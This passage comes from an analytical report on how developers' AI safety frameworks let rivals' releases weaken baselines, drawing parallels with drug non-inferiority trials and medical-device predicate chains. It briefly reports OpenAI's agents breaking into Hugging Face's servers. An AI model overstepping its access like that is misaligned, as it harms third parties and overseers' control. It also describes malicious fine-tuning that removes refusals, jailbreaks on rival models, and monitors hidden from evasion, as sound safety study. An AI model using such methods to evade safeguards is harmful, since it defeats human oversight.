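The illustration supports the Forum's objection about competitors. Once a model at 120 is out, a developer who keeps to the limit of 110 protects almost nobody, because attackers will use the other model. The developer's honest customers get a worse product, and some will move to the company that broke the rule. A fixed baseline therefore puts careful developers at a disadvantage when only some developers use it. Other industries avoid this because a regulator applies the limit to everyone. Koessler and colleagues cite the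 American aviation standard that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

A comparison with 2023 goes out of date if, for example, laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, but this is a weaker reason to count other AI models in the baseline than it seems. Developers can update the baseline for changes outside AI and still leave other models out. Including them is what allows many small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Cheaper equipment may also make a model's advice more dangerous, because more people could act on it.

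### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical researchers have long worried about a similar problem in drug trials. Ideally, a new drug would be tested against a placebo before regulators approve it. But *Through the looking glass*, an explanation of non-inferiority trials, notes that giving some patients a placebo may be unethical when an existing drug is known to save lives. Researchers may then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug if, for example, it is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

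Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, define bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which the next generation is tested, so that treatments get worse over time. *A victim of its own progress* describes this risk for drugs that prevent migraine. Drug B may be almost as good as drug A, and drug C almost as good as drug B, but nobody has checked how much of A's advantage over a placebo remains in C.

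Regulators limit how much less effective a new drug may be than the existing one. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, their guidelines typically aim to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect, and more if doctors would not accept that much loss. But if three generations in a row each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the last would have an eighth of the original effect. Setting every margin from the original drug's results against a placebo would keep the minimum at half of the original effect. *A victim of its own progress* recommends using such results for at least part of the margin, which in effect restores a fixed baseline.

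The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the arithmetic showing that it can. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not protect treatment effects from degrading on average. This finding is about what margins can prevent, and a measured decline from one generation of a drug to the next would be stronger evidence. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models four successive trials, in which the new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. A well-run trial has about a 2.5% chance of accepting a drug that is too weak. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike, and that chance can rise to between 8% and 10%.

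By those percentages, well-run trials offer good protection. Suppose each of four successive drugs is worse than the last by the full margin, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that all four pass is about one in 2.6 million. If patients switching groups raises each drug's chance to 10%, the chance that all four pass is one in 10,000, which is much higher but still small.

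The parallel with AI fails mainly here, and in ways that make AI's position look worse. A drug that is worse than its comparator by the full margin will almost always fail its trial, because the maker has to show with statistical confidence that the drug is better than that, whereas a model that adds the full permitted increase in risk passes every time. Drug companies also don't want to make their drugs weaker, but AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, and skill at finding software flaws tends to come with skill at writing software. Doctors can go back to drug A if drug C disappoints, while a downloaded model stays in use alongside its successors.

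In another respect, AI developers are better off than drug researchers. They can keep something like a placebo group in every generation of tests by comparing people using a model with people using only the internet. Withholding the model doesn't put patients at risk, as withholding a treatment can.

Heart surgery offers a closer match. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns of possible bio-creep in stents and artificial heart valves when researchers test each generation only against the previous one. Some of these trials allowed a relative margin above 1.5, so a device could pass even if bad outcomes were one and a half times as common as with the older device. The review also warns against accepting a loss in exchange for theoretical benefits. Engineers designed one stent to be absorbed by the body over time, expecting fewer late blood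 clots. Several trials found it non-inferior on early clots, but the hoped-for benefits might not appear, and it could do worse than conventional stents.

### Chains of equivalent medical devices

A comparison with an existing product is informative only if there is good evidence about that product. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing two unproven therapies are equivalent does little to advance knowledge. For decades, American regulators allowed comparisons of this kind for medical devices.

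Under the 510(k) route, a company can sell a new medical device in the United States if it shows "substantial equivalence" to one already on the market, which regulators call a predicate. In 1976, Congress created three classes of device and intended the riskiest to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical data, but it temporarily let them use 510(k). In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using 510(k), including hip implants in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup.

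The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind it through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ASR XL combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal-on-metal contact and an unusually large ball. The FDA had compared these features with different earlier devices, none of which had all three. Each comparison could look reasonable although nobody had tested the combination in patients.

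The British registry of joint replacements reported in 2010 that surgeons had replaced or repaired about 13% of these implants within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, then withdrew it worldwide in 2010. Other metal-on-metal hips failed too. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 American patients had received a metal-on-metal hip, and that one type failed in nearly half of cases within six years. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg described painful implants, chromium in the blood, and repeat operations that can leave people in wheelchairs or even kill them.

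On paper, the 510(k) route resembles the rule with a step of zero, because the FDA clears a device if it is no less safe and no less effective than its predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, explains how the standard slips anyway. The FDA has no clear official definition of some key terms, and its reviewers apply them inconsistently. Over time they have accepted heavily altered devices, and even new kinds of device, as equivalent to old ones.

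Ardaugh and colleagues note that under the 510(k) process, a company can use a device as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. A recalled device can therefore remain a standard for new ones, much as a regretted model release would for later models.

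The hip case doesn't prove that long chains cause failures. Ardaugh and colleagues chose a device they already knew had failed, and long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and found 771 links among 477 different products. The better-supported lesson is that nobody had to test the hip in patients, because each maker could point to an earlier device. Even here, Ardaugh and colleagues say only that a clinical trial "might have identified the high revision rate", in a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

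The hip implant case differs from open-weight models in what happened next. An Australian registry recorded operations on all kinds of hip implant, so researchers could see within nine months that the ASR was failing more often than conventional hips. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what people do with downloaded models. The FDA also ordered studies of failed implants, which had worn more than the laboratory tests before clearance had predicted, and it could change the rule. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, since May 2016 all makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements have had to stop selling them until they obtain premarket approval, and none on the American market has it. Patients who already had the implants still had to live with them or undergo surgery, but after the rule changed, no company could bring a new one to market by comparing it to the old ones.

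## What do developers' safety frameworks allow when a rival releases first?

American regulators eventually stopped companies from justifying new metal hips by comparing them with old ones, but AI developers mostly set their own rules for such comparisons in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

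Some companies' frameworks include an escape clause that lets them relax the safeguards normally required for a model past a capability threshold if a rival offers the same capability with weaker safeguards. Other companies use a relative threshold, which counts only the help a model gives beyond existing tools. A rival's release adds to those tools, so the threshold rises automatically.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 38 could with the best open-weight model now available, and 40 could with a company's new model. The company's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that raises the number by 15 or more. The new model adds 30 compared with 2021, so the company needs the safeguards unless it invokes an escape clause. If the company instead compares it with the existing open-weight model, the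 increase is only 2, and the framework doesn't require the safeguards even without the escape clause.

Outsiders can more easily tell when a company uses an escape clause than when it relies on a relative threshold, because the company has to admit that its model is dangerous before it makes an exception. With a relative threshold, the company can truthfully report that its model did not exceed the threshold.

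Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each text.

| Company | Date of the text | Type of rule | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, replaced in February 2026 | Escape clause | The safeguards Anthropic requires of itself |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Escape clause | The safeguards in one area of capability |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Escape clause for security | How closely the company guards a model's weights |
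| Meta | February 2025 | Relative threshold | Whether a model counts as "critical" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Relative threshold | The capability level Microsoft assigns to a model |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Relative threshold, if "existing tools" include AI models | Whether a model crosses the weapons or hacking threshold |

### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and colleagues, the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. Anthropic's own AI would have to be useful for stopping that actor, and the company would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

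Anthropic wrote a much broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in the May 2025 revision. The clause applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to reduce that risk through regulation.

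In 2023, the company would have loosened its rules to help prevent a catastrophe. From 2024, it could loosen them if doing so would add little to a danger someone else had created. The newer condition covers many more situations, because a rival can be careless without being a clearly bad actor.

The words "on track to imminently pass" also let Anthropic act on a forecast. Koessler and colleagues had warned about companies that count the models they expect from competitors. If two companies had this clause and each believed the other was about to cross a threshold without safeguards, both could lower their protections before either had done so.

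Anthropic's promise to address the overall risk is unusual. In the passages that Williams and colleagues collected from the six frameworks, no other company promises to ask for regulation when it relaxes its rules. The promise partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk that nobody adds up, since Anthropic would at least have to discuss the total. But asking for regulation reduces the risk only if the government agrees, and the clause did not say how far the safeguards could fall in the meantime.

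Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version in February 2026, so the clause shows how the company reasoned from October 2024 until then.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a section headed "Marginal risk". In the change log, OpenAI describes this as a clarification of its focus, although the provision for a less careful rival was new.

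The section applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
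2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support the claim that they are more protective.

The exception covers only one area at a time, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protections against biological weapons. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that gives a few users dangerous health advice falls outside this definition, so the first condition doesn't protect against accidents that small.

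The first condition should be hardest to meet when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI requires safeguards against models that might cause severe harm without being told to, for example by evading human control. A rival's unsafe system does not make OpenAI's any less likely to do this, so removing those safeguards would add almost the full risk of another unsafe system. The condition is easier to meet for misuse, because an attacker may already have another tool.

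Under the fourth condition, OpenAI promises to provide information about whose safeguards are stronger, but it doesn't promise in that section to publish the assessment that overall risk will stay about the same. Elsewhere in the framework, the company says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI says that the third condition is there to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Suppose someone could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30. OpenAI could fall to 31 but no further. If every company followed the same rule, the lowest score would stay at 30. Anthropic's clause had no such floor. A company could drop to 25 because its rival was at 30, and the rival could then drop to 20, with each judging that its own step added little risk.

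The condition therefore stops companies from undercutting one another, but it still lets all their scores fall from 80 to 31 after one careless release. It offers even less protection when that release is an open-weight model, because anyone can remove the model's refusals and nobody monitors its use. Its score is close to zero, so almost any closed model with some monitoring is more protective.

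Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The section could permit this, since it covers both High and Critical capability, but Fortune's summary leaves out the four conditions. In the same framework, OpenAI also commits to halting further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. It does not explain which passage would take priority.

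### How a rival's model counts without the clause

OpenAI can also take rivals into account in its ordinary deployment decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each new deployment are sufficient. It considers the model's capabilities, the harms they could lead to and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

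This passage includes none of the four conditions, and public evidence is a lower standard than rigorous confirmation. If the group decided that moderate safeguards were enough because a rival's model was already available, OpenAI could say that it had applied its existing standard and had no relaxation to acknowledge. The company may intend any such decision to go through the four conditions, but the framework doesn't say so. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models when it published the weights.

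The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's thresholds are firmer than its rules on safeguards. A model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The High threshold for speeding up AI research uses OpenAI's researchers in 2024 as its baseline. A rival's release can't raise either threshold, because both baselines are fixed. OpenAI therefore has to classify a model that meets the biology threshold as High even if similar models are already public.

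The cybersecurity threshold is less clear. A model reaches High if, for example, it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyberattacks, but OpenAI doesn't specify the date at which a bottleneck must exist to count. Once a downloadable model has removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that the next model doesn't remove it. The Critical threshold avoids this problem because it describes what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

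### OpenAI's rules in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework contains no clause that relaxes safeguards after a rival's release. If the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added protections. The framework also keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons.

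The new framework still leaves some room for comparisons. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use to assess risk. The new framework also does not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI's announcement calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

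The location of the escape clause matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI designated the new document as its framework under that law. Promises in that document carry a legal risk that OpenAI avoids by keeping its more flexible provisions elsewhere, whether or not that was the purpose.

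In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of standards, because much of the document dated from 2023 and the company's models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside the company.

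Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that takes on this overhead while its rivals do not has an obvious reason to want an escape clause. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for such a clause, though they suspect it matters. They add that strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for later regulation.

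In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework it had applied. No post on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November has a title announcing a new version, so the four conditions from April 2025 appear to have remained OpenAI's published position.

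### Google DeepMind's rule on security

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. The second, in February 2025, said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Read literally, that statement could have put the whole framework in doubt whenever rivals did less. Google DeepMind removed it from the third version in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues.

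Google DeepMind kept a weaker form of the idea. It writes that some protections are much less valuable to society unless all the relevant organisations adopt them. This is a reason to seek an industry-wide agreement, but it could also be a reason to do less until there is one. The company doesn't commit to either.

The third version makes an exception for security, meaning the measures that protect a model's weights from theft. Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

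This is one of the better uses of marginal-risk reasoning. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without monitoring or filters. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the thief could have downloaded that instead, so strong security would prevent little misuse. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is also closed, because the thief would still have to steal it. "Publicly available" could include a closed model that anyone can use through an app, so Google DeepMind would do better to specify downloadable weights.

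As GLM-5.2's uneven results showed, the models would also have to match in every dangerous skill. A company that relied only on short hacking tests could conclude that its weights were hardly worth stealing when they would still give a thief new capabilities.

Google DeepMind may also lower a security level if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. This exception doesn't depend on what rivals have released, so it could allow the company to publish the first open-weight model at a new level of capability.

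Google DeepMind's page announcing the third version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) is marked as updated on 17 April 2026, so some of the September 2025 wording may have changed.

### Thresholds that rise with other models

Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. Meta calls such a model "uniquely enabling", meaning it is an essential controlling factor in the outcome.

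If Meta were first to build a model that could enable such a catastrophe, the model would be critical. If a rival published an equally capable open-weight model a month before Meta finished its tests, Meta's model would no longer be essential to the catastrophe, even though the model itself had not changed. Meta would not need an exception or have to show that its safeguards were better than the rival's. Meta may be stricter in practice than its definition requires.

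When Meta decides how to release a model below the critical threshold, it also weighs the model's benefits. Williams and colleagues note that this makes Meta more likely to accept weaker protections, which other companies can then cite in their own comparisons.

Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, "including currently available open-weights models". It weighs this alongside safeguards and the state of society's defences, and the result helps determine whether Microsoft says that a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level.

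The word "currently" means the baseline moves. Suppose Microsoft tests a model in January and finds that it helps novice hackers far more than anything they could download. In June, another company publishes a model that gives almost the same help. If Microsoft then retested its model, it could assign a lower level, even though the model would be just as useful to a hacker as before. Comparing a model with what hackers can already download helps Microsoft decide whether to withhold it, but the comparison is less useful for describing what the model can do, because anyone who reads only the rating won't see the growth in capability.

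Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model provides "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. The example suggests comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, in which case the threshold could stay roughly where it is. But open-weight models are also existing tools, and Amazon doesn't exclude them. If the company counts them, the threshold could rise with every new open-weight release.

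The simplest remedy would be to measure each model against a baseline from a fixed date, such as 2021. OpenAI's biology threshold shows that a company can assess what a model adds without including other AI models in the baseline. A company could then report separately how its model compares with those now available, so that readers would see both the total increase since 2021 and the most recent increase.

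### Checking what a rival has done

An escape clause is safe only if the company is right about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues divide checking this into three steps: assessing what the rival's model can do, how well the rival protects it, and whether weaker safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. They found that the frameworks don't explain how companies would carry out any of these steps.

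In the first step, the danger is that a company will overestimate the rival's model. If it relaxes its safeguards in response to a capability that model doesn't have, it becomes the first to offer that capability with weak protection. Even testing one's own model is difficult, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. The rival's published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate its performance. Companies sometimes help by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

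In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could not pass without showing that they had sufficient safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they argued common standards would stop careful developers from losing out to others. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

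The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from internal code.

These problems are much smaller for an open-weight model, because any company can download it, test it and publish results that others can repeat. The tests may still miss something, but the company doesn't have to trust the rival's account.

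The second step is to find out whether the rival has equivalent safeguards. A company risks underestimating them because many are invisible from outside. A rival may keep its monitoring secret to make it harder to evade. It may also use a different method that works equally well, such as filtering requests instead of training a model to refuse them. Companies also lack rigorous ways to judge their own safeguards, so they have little to compare a rival's with.

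An outsider would lack much of the information OpenAI uses to test its own safeguards. The measures it lists include how often people find jailbreaks, how quickly it fixes them, how fast staff respond to suspicious activity and how many accounts testers can create without detection. A competitor could look for jailbreaks in a rival's chatbot, but it could not see the rival's staff investigating a suspicious account.

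InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, weakening its competitive position, even though it said it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The same uncertainty should make it hard for OpenAI to meet its own requirement of rigorous confirmation when a rival's model is closed.

When a rival releases an open-weight model, a company already knows that the rival can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies. The only remaining safeguards are in the weights, and the company can test how easily it can remove them. Refusals rarely survive this, but the effects of filtering the training data can, so the company would have to check whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge before treating it as unprotected.

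In the third step, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, which safeguards it could reduce and by how much. It also has to consider whether attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain from using both. None of the companies gives a number for an acceptable increase.

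A company can more easily treat a rival's release as a lasting part of the baseline if it is open-weight, because the model will still be available next year. A closed rival might restore its safeguards next week, and a company that had weakened its own would then be less careful than its rival. But nobody can see who is using downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or how many potential attackers have failed to get them working.

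Williams and colleagues also warn that bias may lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's, particularly when relaxing its own would save money. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay "more protective" depends on the same comparison.

Escape clauses are easiest to invoke when the rival's model is open-weight, because a company can measure the model's capabilities, show that it has few lasting safeguards, and keep its own safeguards more protective with little effort. The only demanding condition left is that total risk should not rise, and companies have the most freedom to judge that condition for themselves.

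### How outside graders rated the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the research group SaferAI graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

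These scores cover everything from identifying risks to managing staff, not just the escape clauses. Anthropic ranked first while its policy contained such a clause. SaferAI treats comparisons with competitors as part of a wider problem of how much discretion companies keep at important moments, and warns that such comparisons "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

In SaferAI's model of a good framework, a company sets a maximum tolerable risk, chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming too dangerous, and specifies how strong the safeguards must be once that sign appears. Under an escape clause, the company no longer requires the same safeguards when the sign appears, while a relative threshold changes the sign itself. If the company had stated a maximum tolerable risk, outsiders could at least check whether the weaker protection still met it, but as noted earlier,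 every company scored poorly on stating one.

SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. It recommends change logs so that outsiders can tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. OpenAI publishes one, but readers of its entry on marginal risk would have to check the earlier version to learn that the escape clause was new.

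*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, calls OpenAI's standard for High safeguards "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. If outsiders don't know exactly what the standard normally requires, they will struggle to tell when OpenAI has dropped below it. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment would then depend on the company recognising that it had made one.

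SaferAI's grades measure whether a company has written down a commitment. They are weak evidence of how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short framework could do badly. Another grader might also have scored some passages differently. The low scores may also reflect how new the field is, as SaferAI acknowledges.

Its findings on oversight matter most for escape clauses, because someone has to check the company's judgment about its rival. The median score for a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most of these frameworks provide for no independent internal auditor to check a claim that a competitor's safeguards were weaker.

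## How did OpenAI use existing open models to justify releasing gpt-oss?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, after years of keeping its language models closed. It justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with open-weight models that other companies had already published. It did not invoke the escape clause it had added to its safety framework four months earlier, because it concluded that gpt-oss fell below the framework's High threshold.

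### OpenAI's two questions

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model, as released, did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in speeding up AI research. That finding covers only people who use the model as OpenAI built it. Because anyone can retrain downloaded weights, OpenAI asked two more questions:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
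2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

OpenAI answered no to both. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had stayed below High.

The two questions use different baselines. For biology, the first uses the fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold, while the second uses one that changes over time because it includes any open models other developers have published by the time of the test.

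OpenAI asked the second question only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest. For hacking, its researchers compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. OpenAI's cybersecurity case for release therefore depended mainly on gpt-oss being too weak, rather than on what existing open models could already do.

### Imitating an attacker

OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

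OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them and answered difficult science questions about as well as before. They then trained one version for biology, teaching it to search the web as it reasoned and giving it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained another version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking contests in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They described the method only in general terms and kept the retrained models private.

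The hacking version barely improved. Its score on professional-level contests, which the researchers had kept out of its training, rose by less than the margin of error and was 3 percentage points below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web access didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

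Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. A later model that is better at long tasks could therefore be a better hacker without special training. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

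The biology training worked better, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the web. So OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss and its rivals depends mainly on the biology scores.

### The biology scores

Wallace and colleagues used four main tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn through laboratory work or by knowing the right specialists. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model gets a common laboratory procedure with an error in it, along with the failed result, and must explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench uses the same format for 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online.

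Wallace and colleagues present their scores in charts, so the percentages below come from an unofficial summary of their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, on the website Paper Notes and are approximate. In the summary, o3 scores about one point higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was one point ahead. The expert scores come from OpenAI's documents.

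| Test | Experts | gpt-oss-120b as released | gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking | o3, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0 (refused) | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

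The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and lower than two of the competing open models on Gryphon Free Response, but it led on both tests of fixing failed experiments. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was about 7 points, and Wallace and colleagues report that both the fine-tuned and original versions beat the competing open models there by a statistically significant margin.

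OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its results and warns that some are several points wide. ProtocolQA, for example, has 108 questions. If a model answered each one once and scored 28%, the margin of error from chance alone would be roughly 8 points either way. Repeated attempts would narrow that margin somewhat, but a 4-point lead over DeepSeek R1 could still be luck.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In its wider assessment, which included testing by hand, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

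### A baseline that moved during the tests

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio did too, because R1 was then the most capable open-weight model, and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot, then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tests relevant to biosecurity. It concluded that these models were so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

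Two new open models had made the release of gpt-oss easier to justify, though gpt-oss itself had not changed. OpenAI might still have concluded that gpt-oss was not a "significant" advance if it had finished its tests before those models appeared, because it never gave a number for "significant", and 3 to 5 points might not have counted. But the case shows how quickly the baseline can rise. If a developer waits a few weeks, other companies may release models that make its own no longer a significant advance.

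### Which way the design pushes the result

OpenAI made several choices when it compared the models, and they don't all push in the same direction.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals it had not fine-tuned, and it gave only gpt-oss a web browser. Both choices make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably is. On tacit knowledge, for example, training and browsing raised gpt-oss's score by almost 8 points. If the same treatment had raised Kimi K2's score by even half as much, Kimi K2 would have scored higher than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst the rivals could do, and they say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model. OpenAI did reduce this difference in treatment in two ways. It used Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing would help an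 open model. It also states in a revised model card that it used jailbreaks to get around the rivals' refusals on the Gryphon questions.

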